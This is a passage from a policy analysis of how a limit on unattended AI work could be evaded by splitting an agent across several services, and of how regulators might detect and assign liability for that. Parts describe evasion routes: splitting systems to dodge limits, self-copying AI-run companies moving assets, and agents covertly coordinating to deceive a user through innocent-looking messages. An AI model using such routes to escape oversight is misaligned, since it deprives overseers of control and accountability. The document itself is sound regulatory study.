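The flow of data between services is the closest thing to a conveyor. One service's result becomes part of the next service's input, with no person in between, and the program sends the planner the same goal 200 times with a growing record of what has happened. Anyone who could read the program or its logs would clearly see this. But data also flows this way through the invoice program, so the flow is good evidence that the services form one system and poor evidence that the system is autonomous.

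Just as the bureau restricts chips by density, a regulator could restrict AI agents by something that splitting doesn't reduce, such as the planner's ability. Dividing an agent into five services shortens each service's work, but if the planner is the same general model, each of its answers is as good as before. The regulator could test planners and restrict those above a certain level. However, the chip rule exempts most chips in home computers, while a restriction on planners would be harder to confine because the same AI model serves both the shop and people planning holidays.

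Elapsed time may be more promising. Each of the shop's five services works for only 33 hours and 20 minutes in total, but the program calls every service in every round. At ten minutes a call, about 166 hours pass between the start of each service's first call and the start of its last. Dividing the agent into ten services instead of five would reduce the hours each one works but barely change that span.

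The span is easy to measure and would exceed the 24-hour limit for each service separately, but it doesn't show that the work was unattended. Someone who asks a planning service for advice every morning for a week produces almost the same span, so a regulator would also need a record of when a person approved the next steps.

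## Who could notice that separate services work as one, and who would answer for it?

In the online shop, where five services and a short program sell lamps for a week, nearly all the evidence is on one computer. The program contains the goal and can log all 1,000 calls and their answers, while everyone else has only fragments of the evidence.

| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
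| Planning service | The goal and a growing record of results, 200 times | Whether a person approved each step |
| Memory service | Everything the program stores | Who uses the records, and for what |
| Action service | 200 instructions and the accounts they affect | The goal |
| Checking service | 200 steps, each with its result | What happens after it returns pass or fail |
| Scheduling service | 200 requests for a time | What happens at those times |
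| Cloud company hosting the program | A small program that contacts five firms all week | Usually, the content of the messages |
| Card company | Payments to five AI firms | What the shop used them for |
| Login service | Which accounts the program opened, and when | What it did there |
| Owner | Everything | Nothing, though the owner may not have looked since Monday |

Among the outsiders, the planning service's provider is best placed to notice. An employee who read the last of the 200 requests would probably realise that a program had been running the shop for days. But usually only software screens the requests, and if it checks each one separately, it can miss a task divided among many. To find the pattern, the provider would have to keep the requests and compare them. It still couldn't tell whether the owner had approved each step, which the imagined 24-hour law depends on.

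### What would connect the fragments

One way to connect them is to give every program its own identifier. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) reports that most companies let AI agents use a person's login or a general company account. In the shop, all five firms see the owner's account, so they can't tell the owner from the program. When one agent passes work to another, it can be impossible to tell later which one acted.

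Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, want governments to register AI systems. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, they have in mind a national registry with IDs like licence plates, each tying an agent to a human supervisor. If the shop's program sent such an ID with every request, the five firms could discover that they were all serving one system. But anyone who obtained their combined records could also reconstruct the shop's week, including its suppliers and prices. The scheme also relies on people registering. An owner who has never heard of the law wouldn't think to register a loop that a friend wrote in an afternoon. Police can see that a car has no plate, but a request without an ID looks like one from a person.

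AI firms and cloud companies could instead verify their customers' identities, as banks do before they add up deposits. A company number would then link the shop's accounts at all five firms. If a check cost $2, a firm with ten million customers would spend $20 million, and the other four firms would have to repeat the checks. People without the right documents would lose access, and each firm would hold records that thieves want. The checks would show only who the customer is, so they would be of little use without a record of what the customer's programs do.

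Such records are cheap to keep. Suppose a firm answers a billion requests a day and stores 200 bytes about each, enough for the time, the account and the length. Storing a year's records, 73 terabytes, would cost about $17,500 a year at $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping the full text, at an average of 40 kilobytes per request, would cost about $3.5 million, still a small sum for a firm of that size. The bigger problem is privacy, because the text includes medical questions, legal problems and business plans. Keeping only times and accounts would reveal much less about users, but the firm could then tell only that the calls went on for a week.

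Firms could also report customers with long-running loops to a shared body that matches the reports. Suppose the five firms have a million customers between them, of whom 10,000 run unattended loops past the limit. A screening method that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would report 9,500 customers correctly and 49,500 by mistake, so about one report in six would be right. Competition authorities may also object to competing firms sharing information about their customers.

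Officials could look for unusual groups instead of unusual customers. To recognise general intelligence emerging across a network, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of data. Monitoring on this scale would probably miss the shop, because it would be a tiny cluster among a great many and its program does nothing that a single agent couldn't.

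The easiest option is to require whoever runs the loop to keep its log, because that person already has all the evidence, including any approvals. A dishonest owner could alter or delete the log, so the requirement would work best with people who want to comply and in investigations that can compare the log with the five firms' records.

### Models on private machines

Apart from the registry and the owner's own log, these measures depend on a firm between the customer and the model. Some developers publish models for anyone to download, and an owner with suitable hardware can run one themselves. No provider then keeps logs or checks anyone's identity. If the program runs on the same machine, no cloud company is involved either.

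The shop's advertising platform, bank and suppliers could each refuse a suspicious instruction from it, but none could see that a program had been working alone for a week. This gap is narrower for the very capable planners that Cohen and colleagues want to ban, because the largest models, which a lamp shop doesn't need, run on specialised servers that few people own.

### What each person would have to know

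Suppose that on Thursday a manufacturer emails the shop to recall a lamp that can overheat, and offers a refund for unsold stock. The program has instructed the action service to list any refund offers in the inbox, so the service reports the refund but not the reason for it. The checking service passes the answer because it matches the instruction. The planning service calculates that the shop would earn more by selling the last 60 lamps at a discount, and the program puts them on sale. One of the lamps starts a fire in a customer's home.

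The customer would probably sue the shop that sold the lamp and the company that made it. It is harder to say who else should share the cost, and who would answer for the week of unattended work if the 24-hour law existed. A claim for damages usually depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and a criminal charge usually depends on what they knew or intended.

The table shows what a court or a drafter might require of each party. The operator is whoever runs the program and holds its passwords, and the end user is the person it works for. The shop's owner is both, but if the owner had hired a company to run the system, that company would be the operator.

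| Party | To answer for the fire | To answer for breaking the 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of one service | Could have foreseen that leaving out a safety warning might hurt someone, and did too little about it | Knew that this customer was running a forbidden agent, and kept helping |
| Author of open-source glue code | Published code with a fault that caused the omission | Wrote it to defeat the limit, or for a customer who they knew would exceed it |
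| Operator | Left the shop running with nobody reading safety notices | Knew that the program had run for more than a day without approval |
| End user | Ignored a warning, or asked for something plainly dangerous | Asked for a week of unattended selling and knew how the operator would provide it |

It is hard to decide how specific a supplier's knowledge must be before it is liable. A firm with a million customers knows that some of them run unattended loops but not which ones. If that general knowledge were enough, the maker of every general model would be liable for every split system that used it, and would have to inspect all its customers. If the firm had to know about the particular customer, it would have a good reason not to look. A drafter could instead require a supplier to act once it receives a specific warning, such as a notice from a regulator.

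People who publish open-source code know even less, since they have no list of users and can't recall copies. Their licences usually disclaim liability, which may protect them from people who use the code but not necessarily from a stranger whose house burns down. Making them answer for every use would also affect people who write loops for backing up files. The friend who wrote this shop's program is more exposed to liability than someone who posts code for anyone to use, as under the SEC's approach to exchanges. That is a little uncomfortable, since the friend did it as a favour.

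The operator has the most information and can take the easiest precautions, such as reading the inbox once a day, so it makes sense for the operator to carry most of the responsibility. The EU's AI Act is consistent with this, because it would probably give a provider's duties to a company that joins services into a high-risk system.

But operators may not know everything their systems do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can create further agents, including copies that do their own work, and that the person legally responsible may not know they exist. An agent can also hand part of a task to an existing agent, which raises the question of whether anyone authorised the handover. In the shop, the action service might pass the inbox to another firm's agent without telling the owner. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose such handovers. It is harder to meet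 the paper's other objection, that the law holds the person liable only after the agent has acted and so can't stop the act itself.

### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant sued for developing, modifying or using AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

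No defendant was known to have won with this argument, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill. Its one example of an attempt involved Air Canada. In 2022, the airline's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount and described the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

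Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text expressly lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and the fault of others.

That last exception matters for split systems because the shop's owner, the friend and the five firms could all blame one another. The owner still couldn't tell a California court that the program decided to sell the lamps, and the planning service's provider couldn't say that its model did. But the injured customer would have to prove every part of the case, perhaps with records from five companies, some of which may have deleted them. The law makes it no easier to prove who caused the harm, as one group that supported it acknowledged.

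AB 316 also defines AI much as the EU's AI Act does, so the friend might argue that the law doesn't cover an ordinary loop because it infers nothing. The customer's lawyer would reply that the program and the five services together make up an AI system, and the court would have to decide whether they do.

A Missouri House bill would go further. As introduced, it would void any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system and leave liability with the people or entities in control of it. Owners would have to supervise any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence. The bill would fit the lamp case well, since the owner was in control and wasn't watching. Neither measure covers a shop that runs unattended for a week and hurts nobody, because nobody would have a reason to sue.

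### When every part passes its check

In the lamp example, each service responds acceptably to the request it receives. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that this is a general problem, because individually safe agents can form an unsafe system whose behaviour nobody could predict by studying them separately. If so, approving one firm or one model at a time cannot show a regulator whether the combined system is safe.

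They also doubt that reading every message would always help. In their example, two agents with hidden faults chat on a public message board. The conversation looks innocent to an overseer, but the agents are using it to coordinate to deceive a user, and a complete log wouldn't reveal this. The shop's program is much easier to investigate because it passes instructions in plain text and hides nothing. The paper deliberately focuses on threats that are possible but not yet common. It also defines a multi-agent system as one with at least two autonomous agents, and most of the shop's services aren't autonomous agents.

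Three researchers at the Spanish bank Santander offer a small proof from lending. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, consider two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy, one of which has a shorter credit history. The lender's software is less certain about that group and subtracts more from its scores to be cautious:

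cautious score = estimated creditworthiness − (*λ* × uncertainty)

Here *λ* sets how cautious the software is. The paper's version also includes random error. The check on the software tests only whether applicants with the same cautious score get the same decision. They always do, so the software passes every time.

Suppose estimated creditworthiness is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, *λ* is 1, and the lender approves cautious scores of 50 or more. If the uncertainty is 5 for people with long histories and 20 for people with short ones, the first group needs an estimate of 55 and the second needs 70. The lender then approves 45% of the first group and 30% of the second. That 15-point gap would break a rule that approval rates may differ by at most 10 points, although no check had failed.

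A single program would produce the same gap, so the proof doesn't depend on having several components. The proof shows that checking a procedure can miss a bad result, which is a good reason to measure results. It is weaker evidence that combining parts creates new dangers, and the paper describes its claim as modest.

Two other failures on the paper's list are closer to the shop's case. Permissions that are each valid can add up to a chain of actions that nobody authorised. There may also be no component or owner who can explain or answer for the joint outcome. This second failure is hard to test for in advance, because nobody knows an efficient general method for deciding whether a group's decision procedure could leave no one responsible.

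The Santander researchers therefore propose monitoring the whole workflow while it runs. One measure scores how closely the components' combined behavior matches what the bank expected, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The bank could reduce the system's authority if the score is low. The researchers say this would work only if every important action passes through a point where the bank can block it, and they want to measure the mistaken stops, delays and lost business it causes. They have tried parts of the idea in simulations but not in a working bank.

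A bank can do this because it owns the workflow. The shop's owner could do a simple version, such as making the program stop if it starts selling stock that a manufacturer wants back. In a market of services that nobody directs, no one owns the whole workflow. Testing individual components better would still help, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call such testing incomplete but not useless.

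### Companies run by AI that copy themselves

So far, a person has always been ultimately responsible. Markovic reports that Hoel, of Bicameral Labs, and Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, worry about "machine corporations", companies that software would run with no person whom a court could imprison.

Some governments are considering something close to this. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human corporation in June 2026. In Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, a draft bill would let AI agents manage a new type of company as a supervised test. According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, nobody had introduced the draft in the state's General Assembly as of 19 November. Quinn compares the idea with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop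 where an AI agent called Luna chooses stock, sets prices and hires staff.

In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organisations governed through software, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves that company's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Human owners also set up shell companies, but unlike them, software can copy itself.

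The threat of punishment would also be weaker. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million and carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so breaking the rule is profitable on average. Human directors who make the same calculation also have to consider prison. If the company has only $10,000 left when it is fined, the regulator collects $10,000. AB 316 wouldn't help much here, because it removes an excuse but doesn't ensure that the defendant can pay.

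Hoel and Aguirre would require every company that is registered or does business in a country to have a person behind it whom officials can identify. That person would need real control of the company and would answer for its conduct. Hoel and Aguirre also want to ban AI reasoning that people can't read, since prosecutors might otherwise have to find a company's intent in millions of unreadable documents. Updated international standards against money laundering could deny banking to companies without such a person.

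They acknowledge that they haven't worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from accepting money to act as the accountable human. The second problem seems especially serious, because a paid stand-in satisfies the wording of the rule without changing who runs the company. "Real control" would need a definition that a court could apply. On the other side, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that giving AI some rights could make humans safer.

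The Delaware draft would partly address the concern. Each company would have to log its activities. According to Fortune (2026), it would also have a single member, a person or another entity, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing to fund it or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. If the member can be another company, though, the chain of ownership might not end with a person. The principal drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the bill is meant to protect owners from liability for actions the AI might take. Many records the companies give regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so outsiders would have trouble noticing a group of linked companies.

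Hoel and Aguirre's rule would make little difference to the lamp shop, which already has an identifiable human who can edit or delete the goal. It also wouldn't settle who is responsible in the market of services, because each firm could name a responsible person and none of them would be responsible for the whole. The rule best suits split systems that would otherwise be operated by a company with nobody behind it.

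### The case that existing tools already do much of the work

Desai and Riedl (2026) are less alarmed in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. It addresses how much authority an agent has, what happens when the agent exceeds it, and what outsiders are entitled to assume. Desai and Riedl use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, but they don't recommend applying it directly to AI agents, which they regard as software that won't respond to incentives and penalties as a human employee would.

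Desai and Riedl look for solutions in ordinary software design. On the internet, a client sends requests to a server, which can fulfil or refuse them. The server accepts only the kinds of request listed in its application programming interface (API), a published set of operations and rules. It can require payment before shipping anything, cap the size of an order or reject a login that lacks permission. They argue that this arrangement limits what an agent can do without authority, in some ways more strongly than the law limits a human agent.

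Desai and Riedl also point out that people already deal with commercial mistakes by software. One founder used AI to build a sales website, write advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing it to prevent more errors. Where existing tools fall short, they propose training agents to follow the duty of loyalty that human agents owe and to avoid conflicts of interest. They also want agents to explain themselves, after a mistake and before acting, so that the user can step in.

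Much of this applies to the shop. The bank could refuse an unusually large payment, and the manufacturer could decline an order from an account that owes it money. An explanation before each important action might have kept the owner from selling the recalled lamps, if the owner had read it. These controls would also work for models running on private machines, because the shop still has to send requests to other companies' servers.

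But a server checks the requests it receives, and in the lamp example every one of them was valid. The email service let the program read the inbox, the shop's website let it change a price, and the bank accepted 60 small payments. Limits on each request can make individual actions safer, but they don't show anyone that the program has been acting unattended for a week. Desai and Riedl are mainly answering fears about rogue purchases, manipulation and defamation, and their case is strong there. It is much less useful to a lawmaker who accepts Cohen and colleagues' argument that some agents are too dangerous to run at all.

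## Can a workable test for combined autonomy be written?

To cover split systems like the online shop, a limit on unattended work needs an aggregate-function test. A workable one has to meet four requirements:

- People can tell in advance whether they comply.
- Officials can observe the facts that decide a case.
- Small redesigns, such as adding a sixth service, don't defeat it.
- It spares ordinary automation, such as nightly backups.

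These requirements conflict. With a precise limit, people know what is allowed, but they also know how to stay just inside it. A flexible standard is harder to evade but also harder to obey. Osmond and Jego found that current definitions of agentic AI cover systems with no special risk from agency, yet leave out the engineering decisions that determine how risky an agent is.

### Four drafts

Each draft below would add to the imagined law against more than 24 hours of unattended work towards a goal.

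- Purpose offence: nobody may divide an AI system among several services, or join services together, in order to evade the limit.
- Aggregation rule: officials add up the unattended running time and the permissions of all AI services under common control, and apply the limits to the totals.
- Capability test: a group of services counts as one system if it routinely completes tasks that no member could complete alone.
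- Orchestrator duty: whoever runs the program that assigns work to AI services must have a person approve its next steps at least every 24 hours, and must keep a log of the approvals.

Under the aggregation rule, "control" has to mean deciding when the services run, because the shop's owner owns none of the five firms. Officials would also have to list what the whole group can do, because permissions can't be added up like hours. For example, if one service can read customers' addresses and another can send email, a program that uses both can send the addresses to a stranger, which neither service could do alone.

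Four cases show how the drafts differ. The first is the online shop with its five services. The second is a payroll program that runs at the end of every month. It uses one AI service to read timesheets and another to look for mistakes, then pays 400 employees, always following the same steps and without anyone's approval. The third is an architecture firm whose 40 staff use 30 AI services and decide for themselves what to do with each result. The fourth is the market in which pricing, forecasting and purchasing services react to one another and nobody directs the whole.

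| Case | Purpose offence | Aggregation rule | Capability test | Orchestrator duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Catches it only if the owner meant to evade the limit | Catches it | Catches it as drafted, but at the cost of the false alarms below | Catches it |
| Payroll program | Spares it | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm, which better wording can remove |
| Architecture firm | Spares it | False alarm if officials simply total the hours | False alarm | Spares it |
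| Market with no orchestrator | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it | Mostly misses it |

### Asking why someone split the system

The purpose offence is the hardest to avoid through redesign. The managers who rebuilt their agent as five services could use ten, or change suppliers every week, and their purpose would stay the same. They know their own purpose, so they know in advance that they are breaking the law, but officials have to infer it from emails or from a change log showing that the single agent was removed in the week the law took effect.

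Motives are often mixed, though. The managers may truthfully say that five cheap services cost less than one good agent. If evasion had to be their only purpose, they would usually escape. If it were enough that the limit influenced the design, the offence would also cover a developer who does what lawmakers wanted by making an agent stop after 23 hours and wait for a person. The wording would have to define evasion as keeping up the unattended work, so the purpose offence would need to include one of the other tests.

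Like the crime of structuring cash, the offence of splitting a system to avoid restrictions does not cover an owner who did not intend to avoid them, or a market of separate services that nobody split from a single system.

### Adding up time and permissions

The aggregation rule covers the shop because about 167 hours pass without any approval. The owner's motive doesn't affect this result, and neither would adding a sixth service.

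Its false alarms come from treating a long running time as a sign of danger. The payroll program may have run for years, and it can move money, which any list of sensitive permissions would include. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that harmless programs of this kind are common. Anthropic had its model Claude score a random sample of 998,481 actions that its models took for customers' programs, rating autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Routine checks that a computer system was healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and 1.7, and cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and 2.2. The scores are rough comparisons, but they suggest that a program's autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

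CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, similarly questions whether training computation, which the AI Act uses to identify the riskiest models, is sufficient or even necessary for estimating risk.

The architecture firm causes a different problem. If ten of its staff each use AI services for three hours, the total is 30 hours in one working day. Drafters could solve this by restarting the clock whenever a person approves the next step, so that only unattended stretches count. A 24-hour limit on such stretches would have affected very few people who worked directly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in early 2026. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and the 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes, about a thirtieth of the limit.

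The test then depends on what counts as approval. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving individual steps in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. So people may watch an agent closely without approving its steps, or click "approve" every morning without watching it. Anthropic concludes that it is too early to require particular kinds of human involvement, and that policymakers should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. That approach would suit Anthropic's business, but the data support it. If the 24-hour law adopted this standard, officials would find it harder to check than a click.

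Outsiders would struggle to observe the total. Anthropic can follow a whole session in its own coding product but cannot reliably link the separate requests that customers' programs, such as the shop's, send to its models. The problem is worse when several firms are involved because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, they have no shared mechanism for combining the evidence. The aggregation rule would therefore rely on the owner's log, so in practice it would resemble the orchestrator duty.

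### Asking what the group can do

Tomašev and colleagues give a criterion for recognising general intelligence in a network of agents, though they were not writing a law. The capability draft shortens it by leaving out their second condition, that the network's abilities span enough kinds of thinking to count as general.

The shortened version can't work as a law, because a legal test that treated gains from working together as a warning sign would flag every well-run team. No single service can run the payroll, just as no single architect can produce a hospital. Human teams also gain ability from the way they work together. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) cites a well-known study in which a group's collective intelligence had almost no correlation with its members' average IQ. It depended on how evenly they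 took turns in conversation and how well they read one another.

Restoring the second condition removes those false alarms, but the test then misses the shop, which does only one narrow kind of work. The shop's planner is also a general model, so it could probably do the whole job alone if given tools and a loop. The full criterion measures how capable a group is, which doesn't determine how long it runs, and even a mediocre group can run for a year.

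To find such a group, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that monitors track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. Monitors could also find stable clusters of agents by drawing an *interaction graph*, with each agent as a point and each exchange of data as a line. Since general ability might build up gradually, they would watch its trend as well as any fixed threshold.

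On such a graph, the shop is a program surrounded by five services, and the payroll program has the same shape with fewer points. The graph is more useful for the market, where the forecasting, purchasing and pricing services would form a ring. An official could find the ring without first finding a responsible person, which none of the other drafts allows.

A test that looks for links between services has two limits. A forecasting service may have 50,000 customers, so somebody has to decide where the group ends. Services can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market. The test would find no link between two such algorithms.

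Somebody also has to draw the graph. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Shared rules could require members to supply the records a graph needs, but nobody can impose that requirement on everyone on the open internet. The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues assumes a more orderly setting, a controlled market in which every agent has a registered identity tied to a legal owner and leaves a record that nobody can alter.

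The monitoring tools are also undeveloped. The design for governing economies of agents in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) monitors single agents and pairs but, by its own account, has no means of analysing the whole network for the clusters that Tomašev and colleagues describe. The danger may still be small, though. According to *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, models that reason fluently on standard tests post in parallel when left together and can't sustain a discussion among several parties. That makes a powerful leaderless group less likely for now, although agents can buy and sell without discussion.

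The best argument for testing groups comes from a theoretical model in *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026). In that model, an operator can turn a loose population of agents into a coordinated one just by improving task routing, protocols and message clarity. The agents themselves don't change, so tests of individual agents would miss the transition. Some populations in the model cannot make the transition, however strong the orchestration. If real systems behave the same way, a regulator would have to retest a group whenever the code connecting its agents changed.

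Nobody could test every combination in advance, because a customer can choose about 8 trillion different groups of five from 1,000 services. Officials could test only the groups that people had already built, so a builder would learn the result too late to rely on it.

### Putting duties on whoever runs the loop

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight needs to shift to the *orchestration layer*, the part of a system that coordinates the others. They list eight tasks this layer performs, including dividing a job into steps, keeping a shared memory, sending results for checking, recovering from errors and pausing for human approval. The shop's short program already does several of these, but it never pauses for approval, the only task on the list that matters under the 24-hour law.

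They also ask whether the EU should create a category for "base agents", general-purpose agents that many other businesses build on. Whoever built a base agent from a general model would take on duties like those of the model's maker, covering matters such as safe tool use and the limits of the agent's autonomy.

The main reason in favour is efficiency, since one firm could deal with a shared risk at its source and spare every customer the work. The software around a model can also add risks that the duties on model makers don't cover. An agent might use a model too small to trigger those duties, or do something dangerous that isn't on the EU's high-risk list. Hacker and Holweg's example is a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops worldwide.

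They counter that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose maker must already manage it. They also argue that another layer of rules would burden the many small firms that build agents, and that cybersecurity and product liability law cover part of the problem. They see no major urgency for reform and consider the base agent "more theoretical than empirically grounded". The European Commission likewise says that the AI Act's existing definitions are enough to cover agents.

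The AI Act doesn't limit unattended work, and neither view settles the question for such a limit. The base-agent duty would also not cover the shop, since its owner joined five services for private use and sells no agent. A smaller proposal from Hacker and Holweg is more useful here. It would require a schedule of human oversight for autonomous agents in high-risk uses, with minimum intervals between reviews and records of the results. The orchestrator duty is that schedule with an interval of one day, extended to agents outside the high-risk list.

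The duty meets the four requirements better than the other drafts. An owner who starts a program and goes home knows they have done so. The duty applies however many services and suppliers are involved. It requires nothing of the architecture firm, which has no program assigning the work. Officials can read the program instead of collecting records from five firms.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tests how well people can judge autonomy from code. Three researchers read the source code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a free toolkit for agents, and scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five features without running it. The table shows how far they agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

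| Feature | What the researchers looked for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Whether the agents' exchanges are fixed, limited or endless | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Whether the agents always, sometimes or never consult a person | 0.65 |
| Environment | How far the system can reach beyond its own container | 0.60 |
| Observability | How easily a person can see what it does | 0.47 |
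| Actions | Whether it can only talk, use set tools or run any code | 0.30 |

They agreed fairly well about the loop and the approvals, but poorly about what a system could do, partly because developers add their own tools. This favours the orchestrator duty over the permissions half of the aggregation rule. A duty that required two features would cover fewer systems than a duty that required only one. Seven of the ten applications had agents that never consulted the user and three allowed endless exchanges, but only two had both features. This is a small pilot with one toolkit, and reading code can't reveal behaviour that appears only when a system runs.

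The payroll program is still a problem because it is also a loop without approvals. The scoring scheme doesn't separate it from the shop, since both call their services in a fixed order and run indefinitely. Foster's distinction between generating a course of action and carrying out a fixed one does separate them, so the duty should cover only programs in which an AI model chooses the next action based on earlier results.

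The reworded duty still doesn't cover most of the market. If each service waits for a request, nobody in the market runs a loop. But a firm whose pricing service starts new rounds by itself does run one, and would have to approve the service's next steps every day. This could add human approval at some of the links between services, but it wouldn't make anyone responsible for the whole market.

### Rare offences among many lawful programs

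If AI firms pooled reports on their customers, most of those reports would be false alarms even if one customer in 100 broke the limit. Prohibited systems may be much rarer than that. Suppose a country has a million systems that combine AI services, including both lawful pipelines and split systems, and 100 of them are prohibited. A test that catches 95% of the prohibited systems and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 95 prohibited systems and 9,999 lawful ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct.

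| Lawful systems wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Prohibited systems flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The rarity of prohibited systems matters as much as the quality of the test. If 10,000 of the million systems were prohibited, the test with a 1% error rate would be right about half the time when it flagged a system.

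A 1% error rate is probably optimistic for any test of whether a person is absent. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of actions appeared to involve a human in some way. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so more than a quarter of the actions probably involved nobody. These are single actions, not whole systems, but most are presumably lawful. Only 0.8% of the sample appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Officials who looked first for unattended systems that take irreversible actions would have far fewer to examine, though these would still include a shop that emails its customers.

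The consequence of a flag matters more than the percentage. If an official spends two hours on each of the 10,094 flags, the work takes about 20,000 hours, or a year for 12 people. That is a reasonable amount of work to find 95 systems that a lawmaker considers dangerous. If a flag instead shuts a system down automatically, the government stops 9,999 lawful programs to catch those 95. The IRS made a similar mistake when it seized lawful money.

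Using two tests helps only if they make different mistakes. If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 90 prohibited systems and 100 lawful ones fail both, so nearly half of the flags are correct. But if a fifth of the lawful systems that wrongly fail the first test also fail the second, because both tests flag programs that run day and night, about 2,000 lawful systems fail both and only 4% of the flags are correct. Two tests that both measure running time would share mistakes in this way. Reading a program's code after its running time has triggered a flag should work better, since the code shows who chooses the steps.

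### Vagueness

A critic could say that even the reworded orchestrator duty leaves honest people unsure what it covers. If a planning service ranks three options and a line of code picks one, it is arguable whether the service has made the choice. The role of approval is just as unclear. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several searches is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, but they don't have an answer.

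Lawmakers can reduce the uncertainty with *safe harbours*, descriptions of arrangements that are always lawful. One could cover programs whose steps a person fixed in advance, which would settle the payroll case. Another could cover programs that stop after 24 hours and wait for a person. A third could cover suppliers that don't choose the customer's actions and have received no warning about that customer.

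Badly drawn safe harbours do harm. Osmond and Jego describe an accidental safe harbour in frameworks that grade agents by level and reserve the word "agentic" for levels 4 and 5. Level 3 agents fall outside that definition, although they already plan and act over many steps with tools. Safe harbours for split systems should therefore describe facts that an official can check in the code, such as a fixed list of steps, not grades of autonomy.

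Businesses whose arrangements fit no description could ask for an *advance ruling* on whether a plan is lawful before they build anything, as they already can with tax authorities for planned transactions. If the owners of 1% of the million systems asked and each ruling took five hours, the work would take about 30 officials, roughly a quarter of the EU AI Office's reported staff in late 2025. Officials would also have to decide which changes end a ruling's protection, a question they haven't settled for factory machinery either.

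### Overreach

The ban would make a shopkeeper an offender for running a harmless program that sells lamps. Lawmakers could instead require a licence to run a program for longer than 24 hours, so that the operator of a harmless one would only have to apply.

The licence could carry conditions that depend on risk. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence. They would also have insurers set premiums by risk. They worry that careless agents can undercut careful ones, because safety checks take computing power and time. A licence that every operator needs would remove some of that advantage.

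Hacker and Holweg propose another way to narrow the rules: a statutory list of transactions that no agent may conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards, such as selling a company's core assets or committing it to more than a set sum, perhaps €1 million. They also want agents to carry a standard certificate of their authority, with traffic-light colours for people and machine-readable data for computers. Their proposals concern contracts, but a list of forbidden acts would also suit split systems because it applies to the act itself, whether one agent or five services led up to it. The list would not help with harm that builds up from thousands of small, permitted acts.

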